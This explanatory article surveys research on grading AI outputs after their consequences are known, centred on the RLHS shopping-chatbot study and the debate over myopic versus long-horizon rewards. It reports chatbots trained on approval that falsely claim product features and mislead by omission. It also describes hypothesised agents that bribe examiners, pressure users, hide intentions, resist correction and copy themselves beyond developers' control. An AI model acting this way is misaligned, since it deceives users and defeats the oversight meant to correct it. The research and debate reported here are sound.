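# Grading AI outputs in hindsight, after their consequences are known

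## Grading an output before or after its effects are known

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly by having an evaluator, either a person or another AI model, grade their outputs. Training then makes outputs like the well-graded ones more common. The evaluator usually grades an output right away, based on how good it looks. Grading in hindsight means waiting for the output's effects, or simulating them, before grading it. This can catch harm that nobody could have spotted at the time. It can also make a system's reward depend on what happens between the output and the grade, which may reward the system for influencing those events. AI safety researchers disagree about how serious that risk is and what to do about it.

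### A television sold as 8K

A customer asks an online shop's assistant for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant recommends a set at $1,010 and says it has 8K. The customer is pleased and buys it. A month later, the customer finds out it only shows 4K.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an almost identical dialogue in *RLHS*. They trained a small language model as a shopping chatbot, using judgements made at the end of each chat, and tested it on a simulated customer. The chatbot had a product listing that the customer could not see. The listing gave the resolution of the $1,010 set as "not specified", but the chatbot sold it as 8K. The cheapest set listed as 8K cost $1,438. Their dialogue does not include the month's wait.

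A grade given at the end of the chat reflects that the assistant was friendly and seemed to have found a bargain, but not what the screen is like, because the customer has not seen it yet. A grade given a month later does take the screen into account. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The $1,438 set would have scored 1, and a pricier 8K set in the same shop, at $1,860, about 0.77. The 4K set scores −1, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing, despite the happy rating at the end of the chat.

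Real people show the same gap. Liang and colleagues had a hundred participants shop with a chatbot trained on end-of-chat judgements. Just after deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and the average fell to 2.65. The session took about five minutes, so the drop reflects disappointment at learning a fact, which is probably milder than the disappointment of living with an unsuitable item for a month.

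The rating at the end of the chat is foresight feedback, a grade that the evaluator gives before knowing the output's effects, so it rests on a prediction of them. Hindsight feedback is a grade that the evaluator gives after seeing the effects, real or simulated. Foresight feedback can be wrong because evaluators forecast badly, and also because the output itself influences their forecast. The claim about 8K made the customer expect a good television, so it led to both the rating and the harm.

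These grades enter training through reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a number called the reward for each action and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets the reward from people, who compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the system to score well with that model. A standard assumption is that a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), where R is what each output is worth to that person, σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. But if the people comparing outputs saw only transcripts, the reward model predicts how appealing a transcript is. Developers now use other training signals too, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*,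 write that human feedback still plays a central role and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

### What a short episode leaves out

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which a system acts and usually receives its score. For a chatbot, it is usually one conversation. If the assistant's reward is final when the chat closes, nothing that happens afterwards can change it. Two answers about a television that please the customer equally get equal reinforcement, even if one leads to a refund request and the other to years of satisfied use. Such a reward neither encourages nor discourages behavior that causes harm later.

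Some safety researchers want this indifference. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that picks its actions in each episode to maximise only that episode's reward, in a setup where changing the outside world would not help it earn more. By default, the paper argues, an agent can gain by acquiring power and interfering with the supply of its own reward. A shopping assistant built this way would gain nothing by, for example, suppressing next week's bad reviews of the television.

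They discuss the problem that the agent has to learn an accurate model of the world from experience. An agent might hypothesise that its reward is whatever number is stored in a certain memory cell, and it could then seem worthwhile to trick the operator into starting a process that alters the cell.

If a grade ignores an output's later effects, later harm goes unpenalised, and there is some evidence that such harm occurs. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users might end up with distorted beliefs or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users in the main analysis sent personal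 messages that the chatbot had drafted and regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). These findings do not show that the same users approved first and regretted it later, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Other effects build up over many chats. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group. The effect is small, but the perceived helpfulness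 of the conversations statistically accounted for about half of it, and helpfulness is what an end-of-chat grade is supposed to reward.

So far this section has assumed that calling a chat "the episode" makes training ignore everything after it. That is not guaranteed. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit such as one chat, from the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences training actually pushes a system to take into account. He describes a test by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between one point for itself and ten points for the next day's agent. If each day is a closed episode, the agent should take the one point. Simple agents did so when trained with policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. But Carlsmith reports that some agents trained with another algorithm,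 Q-learning, chose the ten points for the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm officially ignored reward from later days. Developers therefore have to check what the training algorithm does with the scores.

### Three separate choices

A developer who wants an output's later effects to count has to decide when the evaluator grades it, whether the evaluator sees real or simulated effects, and whether training credits earlier actions for later rewards. Discussions often conflate these decisions.

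In simulated hindsight, a model generates the effects that the evaluator sees, so grading doesn't have to wait for the real ones. The shop could generate a plausible month of television ownership on the afternoon of the sale and have its hindsight grade by evening, instead of waiting a month. An earlier abstract of *RLHS* attributes the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback", which is a claim about what the evaluator knows, but the full method uses a simulator to supply that knowledge without the delay.

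The training algorithm determines whether later rewards are passed back to earlier actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A penalty on day 30 then counts against the action on day 0, without anyone having to trace the connection. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so only an action's immediate score reinforces it.

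The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email whose quality nobody can judge until the reply arrives. Under myopic training, the evaluator has to guess immediately. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the evaluator can give the email a zero and then reward or penalise the agent when the reply comes in, and the algorithm passes that reward or penalty back to the email. Ngo also describes semi-myopia, in which the evaluator scores each action separately, but only after seeing the whole course of events. Here, the evaluator would wait for the reply and then grade the email itself. Ngo concedes that this is more open to manipulation than grading in advance, and whether it keeps any of the safety benefit of myopic training is disputed.

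The television example shows why the dispute arises. On day 30, the shop could issue a new penalty and let the algorithm pass it back to the claim about 8K, or it could look up the old transcript and penalize the claim directly. Either way, an event a month after the claim makes the assistant less likely to repeat it. Even if the algorithm doesn't pass rewards back, later events can still affect the reward if the evaluator has already seen them.

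(The word "hindsight" has another use in this literature. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, work on algorithms that identify which past actions were critical to an outcome. That is a way of passing credit back, and it involves no later judgement by an evaluator.)

### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is how far into the future an output's effects can still change the reward it earns in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for myopic training, which it describes as having an effective horizon of one step. But the horizon also depends on when the evaluator grades. Suppose the customer chats with the assistant on day 0, unpacks the television on day 7 and discovers its resolution on day 30. Suppose also that any grade the shop gives applies to the assistant's answer on day 0.

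| When the shop grades | What the evaluator has seen | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, end of chat | The conversation | The length of the chat |
| Day 7 | The conversation and the unpacked set | One week |
| Day 30 | The conversation, the 4K picture and the customer's regret | One month |
| Day 0, after a simulated month | The conversation and a model's account of the month | The length of the chat, as far as real events go |

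Grading an output on day 30 instead of day 0 lengthens the horizon from minutes to a month, even though the conversation stays the same length. The horizon cannot exceed the length of the training run. Carlsmith notes that if training runs from January to July, no consequence more than six months after an action can have influenced the training.

The simulated case is harder to classify. Real events after day 0 cannot affect the grade, but the grade still depends on a forecast of them. An evaluator who could forecast perfectly would give the same grade on day 0 as on day 30, and Carlsmith admits that this complicates the idea of a horizon. He chooses to count only consequences that actually happen and then affect training, and the table uses the same rule.

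A longer horizon lets the shop punish the false claim. It also creates what safety researchers call a non-myopic incentive, meaning that training rewards the system for bringing about later states of the world, including the state in which the evaluator gives the grade. The system could get a good grade on day 30 by selling the right television, or by talking the customer out of ever checking the resolution. Carlsmith considers month-long episodes of this kind and observes that a system seeking reward would have an incentive to support attempts to seize control of the reward process, provided those attempts led to reward within the month.

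Researchers have taken four positions on this tradeoff. Liang and colleagues propose that evaluators grade simulated consequences, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Others, including Ngo, want real consequences to count, because judging actions without seeing their results demands too much foresight from the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues would exclude observed consequences from the reward and have the evaluator score each action on how useful it looks for what follows. Some researchers propose learning from outcomes without rewarding the system for its influence over them.

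They disagree on three questions. The first is whether a later judgement is better, given that the person making it may have changed in the meantime. The second is whether hindsight grading rewards influence over the future, or whether careful design can avoid that. The third is whether trained models adopt such influence as a goal when the incentive exists.

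## The case for grading simulated consequences

As the television example showed, foresight feedback depends on the evaluator's prediction, which the chatbot's words can distort. The chatbot can therefore earn a good grade by giving advice that will work out well or by making the evaluator too hopeful about advice that won't, and training reinforces whichever earns the grade.

Liang and colleagues base their case for hindsight on this point. They treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. Here the measure is the evaluator's expectation of a good outcome. As a result, the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones, which they call positive illusion. They propose hindsight as the remedy, and they simulate it because letting real people make bad purchases to produce training data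 would be costly and ethically awkward. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), first appeared in January 2025. They published the final version in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue.

### Evidence that approval can reward false optimism

An earlier experiment seemed to show the same failure outside shopping. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check each answer and ten minutes to check each program. After RLHF, people approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

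This evidence now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument was plausible, not whether the answer was right. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer. Under those conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

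Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy on two-option questions rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They reran only one of the setups and did not repeat the human study. When they restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the reasoning step accounts for some of the difference. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

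The correction is still relevant to hindsight because the large gain in accuracy came from giving the grader the facts, which made training reward true answers. Liang and colleagues are betting that facts that only come to light later will have the same effect.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Machine Bullshit*, a closer study of the shopping chatbots they had trained on end-of-chat judgements. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied what the chatbot's private listing showed for the feature the customer wanted, then recorded how often the chatbot claimed the product had the feature.

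| What the listing gave | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot usually claimed the feature regardless of the listing. To test whether training had damaged its grasp of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability it gave each answer as its internal belief. They computed a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the chatbot's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. An index of 0 means claims follow beliefs exactly, or exactly invert them, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated.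 RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The chatbot had kept much of its knowledge of the products but had become less likely to report it.

That pattern fits an incentive problem better than a knowledge problem, and the argument for hindsight depends on the problem being one of incentives. It isn't an independent replication, though, because the chatbots are the same. The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. On 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, four kinds of misleading language became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common after RLHF, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

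One of the four kinds is paltering, or misleading somebody with statements that are literally true. An investment assistant palters if it mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits the risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the customer's utility while holding the others fixed. Paltering reduced utility by 0.49 points before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, a larger reduction than unsupported claims caused. An evaluator who checks each sentence for accuracy would miss paltering, but one who sees how the purchase turned out might catch it.

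### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues state their argument formally by separating the chat from what the customer does afterwards. Suppose the chat ends at time k. The customer's utility over the next N steps is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the customer does, θ stands for the customer's preferences, r is how good that moment is by those preferences, and γ discounts later moments. In the television example, s includes the screen's true resolution and a includes buying the set.

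The customer also leaves the chat in some state of mind, z, which includes whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility that a customer in state of mind z can expect if the world is in state s. The two values are then

Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(· | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(· | w)

In the foresight value, b is the customer's belief about the world. It depends on z, so the chatbot can change it by talking. In the hindsight value, P is the simulator's belief about the world, which depends on the simulator's own information, w. The customer's belief still appears inside EU, because a customer who believes the false claim will buy the set, but it no longer affects how good the set turns out to be.

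Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a customer is going to buy the $1,010 television, which is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer thinks it has 8K with probability p, the foresight value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A sales pitch that moves p from 0.5 to 0.95 raises that value from 0 to 0.9. If the simulator's probability is 0.1, the hindsight value of the purchase is −0.8 both before and after the pitch. The chatbot can then do better only by changing what the customer buys, for example by steering them to the $1,438 set, which does have 8K.

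### From a conversation to a training signal

For their experiments, Liang and colleagues replaced all human evaluators with a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which also generated the outcomes.

1. A simulated customer discusses three products with the chatbot. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features. The customer can see the prices at most, and has one feature that the product must have.
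2. The customer reasons through the options and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulator generates the outcome, such as whether the purchased item has the required feature.
4. The evaluator considers the conversation and the outcome together, compares them with those from a second shop, and picks the more satisfactory shop.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce conversations like the preferred ones.

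Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting, plus 1,000 for validation. The method differs from ordinary RLHF only in adding step 3, so it needs no new training algorithm.

They tried two standard algorithms for step 5. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. The chatbot then generates new replies, and training raises the average of

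reward(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is the chatbot before this stage. The second term penalises replies that have become much more likely than they were at the start, and κ sets how heavily. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the recorded pairs of conversations directly and increases the chatbot's preference for the winner over the loser, relative to π₀. The practical difference is that PPO lets the chatbot try out new replies during training, so it has more opportunity to discover whatever the reward model overrates.

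The procedure also depends on how much of the outcome the evaluator sees. With partial hindsight, the customer learns how the purchased item turned out but not how the others would have, which is close to what real shoppers find out. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets full information.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which partial hindsight wasn't enough. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and one for $770, plus a $584 machine whose listing did not specify the racks. The chatbot trained on end-of-chat judgements recommended the $584 machine as having adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight falsely told the customer that only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. The customer got adjustable racks and would never learn about the $770 machine, so nothing in the outcome counted against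 the reply. Liang and colleagues' measure gives the purchase 770/950, or about 0.81, instead of 1, which is still much better than the −1 for an unsuitable machine.

### Why the simulator must not see the conversation

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If the simulator's prompt included the chat, with the chatbot's false claim that the television has 8K, the simulator might well describe a month of sharp pictures. The false claim would then earn the chatbot a good grade. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the chat out of the simulator's prompt.

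This is why they claim the result holds even when the chatbot's own underlying model generates the outcomes. A poor simulator will often be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. They even suggest the simulator needs to be capable but not necessarily aligned. This assumes that training doesn't also adjust the simulator to produce outcomes that earn high grades.

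Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input prevents only one kind of undeserved grade. If the simulator systematically overrates cheap televisions, training can still teach the chatbot to recommend them, even though nothing the chatbot says can cause that error. The evaluator in step 4 also reads the conversation, so a charming chat can still affect how satisfied the evaluator feels about a known outcome, even though it can't affect the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that letting observed consequences affect the grade can reward influence over those consequences.

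### How much hindsight is enough

An evaluator who sees one month of ownership doesn't see the second month. Liang and colleagues bound the error this causes. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and that an evaluator compares two chatbots after seeing N steps of consequences. Each missing step can shift the comparison by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting shrinks the missing steps by γᴺ⁺¹, γᴺ⁺², and so on. Adding these up gives the largest possible error:

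γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1 per step, two futures can differ by at most 10 points in total, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The paper's theorem extends the same error to the evaluator's choices. It uses the standard assumption from the previous section that an evaluator picks the better option with probability σ(β × the difference in value). The last column of the table shows the result for an output that is truly better by 1 point, with β = 1. An evaluator who saw the whole future would pick that output 73.1% of the time.

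| Steps of hindsight (N) | Largest error | Chance that the evaluator picks the better output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.046 | 72.2% to 74.0% |

Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. After 20 steps, the evaluator could still be slightly more likely to choose the worse output. After 50 steps, the choice is nearly as good as one based on the whole future.

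The number of steps needed depends heavily on γ. Reducing the error to 0.046 takes about 50 steps with γ = 0.9 and about 760 with γ = 0.99. The error shrinks faster at 0.9 because later events get less weight. If each step is a day, a disappointment on day 30 then counts for only about 4% as much as one on day 0, which is odd for a method meant to account for later regret.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator chooses in the noisy but unbiased way the formula describes, and that the consequences shown are accurate, because the error term covers only the missing steps. But a simulator can make mistakes, and a longer simulation gives it more chances to. If it had an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it would get all of the first 20 steps right 36% of the time and all 50 right 8% of the time. Beyond some length, extending the simulation could make the grade less accurate,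 even though the bound keeps shrinking.

The most important assumption is that preferences stay fixed. The formulas use a single θ for the customer before the chat, at the time of purchase and a month later. If living with the television, or talking with the chatbot, changes what the customer wants, the theorem gives no basis for choosing which preferences to use for the grade.

### Results with simulated customers

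Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and every scenario offered three options. The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models from 2023 and 2024. They measured utility as in the television example and rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

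These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7b. Hindsight here means partial hindsight.

| Training | Evaluator's information | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight from the 70B simulator | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight from the 70B simulator | 0.35 | +0.18 |

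Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Yet nearly all the customers were very satisfied with the service, as their satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5.

Hindsight made the average utility positive under both algorithms, but it reduced satisfaction to about 3.8 out of 5 under PPO. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings would think hindsight had made it worse. A utility of +0.18 is also not high, since a customer who never bought anything would get 0. The average could not reach 1 because some scenarios contained no suitable product, but the chatbot was still far from giving reliably good advice.

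Training on end-of-chat judgements produced a wider gap between satisfaction and utility with PPO than with DPO. That would be expected if the gap comes from optimising the evaluator's expectations, because PPO can search for new replies that raise them. With Llama-3-8b in the restaurant and course settings, end-of-chat training again raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

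When the 7-billion-parameter model simulated outcomes for its own customers, the outcomes were less accurate than the stronger simulator's, but most of the gain remained, with utility at +0.12. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a simulator much more capable than the chatbot, which gives more reason to expect it to carry over to the most capable models, since they have no stronger model to simulate for them.

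Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8b only on shopping conversations, but its results on general tests of truthfulness and privacy also changed. On one set of tests for invented facts, its average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. On yes-or-no questions from HaluEval, another such test, its accuracy was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after RLHF and 0.58 after hindsight training. Guessing at random would score about 0.50. On those questions, hindsight training barely improved on the original model, and its main benefit was avoiding the damage that RLHF did. Its gains were larger on other tests. For example, it raised the share of privacy-sensitive requests that the model refused from 0.62 to 0.71, while RLHF reduced it to 0.58.

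### Results with real people

In the second half of the human study from the previous section, another hundred participants used a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots in the study were versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO. After their second rating, buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and Liang and colleagues used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

| | Trained on end-of-chat judgements | Trained with hindsight |
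|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People got much better outcomes from the hindsight-trained chatbot than from the other one, and they liked the two about equally during the chat. The large drop in satisfaction among simulated customers did not appear with real participants, although the two experiments used different models. Participants' first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with their actual utility, while Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

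This is the strongest evidence for the method, because real people made the choices. Its main weakness is that the 200 participants were divided among only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were generated in advance. The study therefore covers many people's reactions to a small sample of chatbot behavior. The small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, mostly reflect the number of participants.

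The participants were also customers of the finished chatbots and did not supply the judgements that trained them. The evidence on whether people grade better after reading a simulated outcome is indirect. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues compare their AI evaluator with humans on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. Its shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

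Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. An evaluator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about one time in twenty. Majority voting also hides disagreement, since a 16-to-14 split would count the same as a unanimous vote. Participants chose a shop after their conversations and purchases, with no mention of simulated outcomes, so the comparison better supports using an AI evaluator for end-of-chat preferences than for judgements in hindsight.

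### Consequences or hidden facts

In all three settings, the chatbot's listing already contained what the customer discovers later. An evaluator who read the listing at the time of the sale could have penalised the false claim about 8K without simulating a month. So it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from seeing consequences and how much from seeing a fact that the customer couldn't see.

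Liang and colleagues study evaluators who mispredict what will happen after the interaction. They distinguish this from a related problem studied by Lang and colleagues, in which evaluators cannot observe everything that an AI does. But in the shop, evaluators mispredict because one attribute is hidden. A useful comparison would have been an evaluator who reads the listing and grades immediately. If that evaluator did as well as one with hindsight, the lesson would be that graders need the relevant facts, as in the story experiment that Chandna and colleagues corrected.

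Simulation would matter more for outcomes that nobody can look up, such as whether the customer will still be using the television in a year or whether career advice will suit someone. These outcomes are harder to simulate and often have no single right answer to check the simulator against. Liang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that complex, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the context, and that people with different tastes and tolerance for risk will value the same outcome differently. They also expect the method to improve as models get better at predicting the world. That seems right for the simulator, but a more capable chatbot would presumably also be better at finding the simulator's mistakes.

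### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A separate group arrived at a similar method by starting from a different complaint. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, were concerned that chatbots answer vague requests too quickly instead of asking what the user wants. They blamed training that rewards each reply on its own. Their method scores a reply by simulating the next few turns and grading the conversation that results:

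reward for a reply = E[R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated future turns | g)],

where g is the user's goal and the average is over possible continuations. R* combines how well the final product matches a reference answer, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A window, w, limits how many future turns the simulation covers. With w = 0, the reward depends only on the reply and the conversation before it.

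In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted code that splits a text file into words. A standard model straight away wrote a program that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The alternative reply was to ask about these choices first. A model that judged helpfulness immediately rated the program higher. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three further turns, the questions scored much higher because they led to code that worked.

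In simulated conversations about editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems, this training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline. It also seems to have helped real users. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time spent fell by 10.4%. However, on a separate set of unambiguous questions, the trained model answered directly only 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model.

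CollabLLM breaks the rule that the simulator must not see the conversation, because its simulated user has to continue that conversation. If the chatbot misleads the simulated user, that user will go on to act misled. A large part of the grade comes from outside the conversation, which protects the method. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how persuasively the chatbot describes it. The engagement rating lacks this protection, since it comes from a model reading the chat, and engagement is also where the gains were largest. On the document task, the engagement score rose by 48% over the best baseline, while similarity to the target document rose by 5%. Real users also found the chatbot more engaging, so the gain need not mean that it was exploiting the judge, but the engagement score alone couldn't rule that out.

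RLHS simulates what happens to the customer after the chat, while CollabLLM simulates only the rest of the chat. Wu and colleagues found that simulating more turns generally helped, but chose two as a reasonable balance between benefit and computation. Liang and colleagues varied how much of an outcome the evaluator saw, but not how many steps the simulation ran. Neither set of experiments tested the benefit of simulating 20 or 50 steps, on which Liang and colleagues' bound depends.

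## The case for grading real consequences

A simulated month of television ownership includes only what the simulator already predicts about televisions, so it will miss an unreported fault that real customers will discover. Supporters of grading real consequences think such discoveries will matter more as AI systems begin to do things that no evaluator knows how to judge in advance.

### Human judgement as a ceiling

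*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes this argument for reinforcement learning as a whole. It calls feedback that people give before the consequences are known "human prejudgement". If an expert wrongly thinks that a science agent's proposed experiment is pointless, training on that judgement makes the agent less likely to propose others like it. The agent therefore can't improve beyond what its raters already recognise as good, a limit the paper calls an "impenetrable ceiling".

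The proposal is to replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the agent's environment. A language tutor could earn reward from the student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could earn it from measured tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by giving feedback in hindsight. Someone who has eaten a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe is predicting one.

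Their main evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more using proof-checking software, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. In both cases, results can be judged exactly and easily, and nobody's life changes while the system learns. This is good evidence that grounded rewards can help a system surpass its human teachers when results can be judged this way. For health advice and teaching, the argument is still a conjecture. Human raters may also limit a system less than they suggest, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had themselves.

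Silver and Sutton also want AI systems to pursue results over long periods. They imagine a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for months and takes steps that have no immediate benefit, or even do harm at first, if they help in the end. A tutor rated at the end of each lesson would get low ratings for exercises that the student hates, even if they raise the exam result.

### A reward that people can correct

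Silver and Sutton accept that this increases some risks. An agent that pursues goals over long periods gives people fewer opportunities to step in, and its reasoning may be harder to interpret if it stops reasoning in human terms. Their main answer is that the reward can change.

In their sketch, a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent optimises this reward, and the user says how satisfied they are. A slower process uses that feedback to adjust how the network chooses and weighs the signals, so that the reward better fits what the user wants. If an agent told to make paperclips began to distress people, the reward would change before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals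 they set for one another, and admit that the method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes is a safety researcher who works on agents of this kind. In his first examples, the agent exploits how success is measured. An agent that earns reward for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to improve a user's Spanish exam result could gather money and bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could then pressure the user into giving positive feedback.

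The adjustable reward doesn't reassure Byrnes either. Suppose the network can weigh a hundred signals, but every possible weighting becomes dangerous when a capable agent optimises it, a situation he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A clever method for choosing among the weightings then doesn't help.

He agrees that correcting rewards by trial and error works now. When developers see an agent in a boat-racing game circling for points instead of finishing the course, they can change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough would treat the correction as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until nobody could correct it. If it then copied itself to computers outside its developers' control, for example, a penalty afterwards would come too late.

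Byrnes supports his central premise, that every weighting is dangerous, with examples and an invitation to propose a counterexample, which falls short of a proof. But Silver and Sutton give no specific reward function that anyone could test, and their answer works only if the agent leaves the channel for corrections alone, which is the point in dispute. Byrnes's objection applies mainly to future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement. He thinks today's language models largely inherit their behavior from human writing, so his argument doesn't show that the systems described below are dangerous.

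He considers making the reward short-term, for example by rewarding fitness over the next hour. That might reduce the danger, he writes, but it would give up the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable systems will probably need long-term goals.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o withdrawal

Feedback from real users isn't always feedback on real consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

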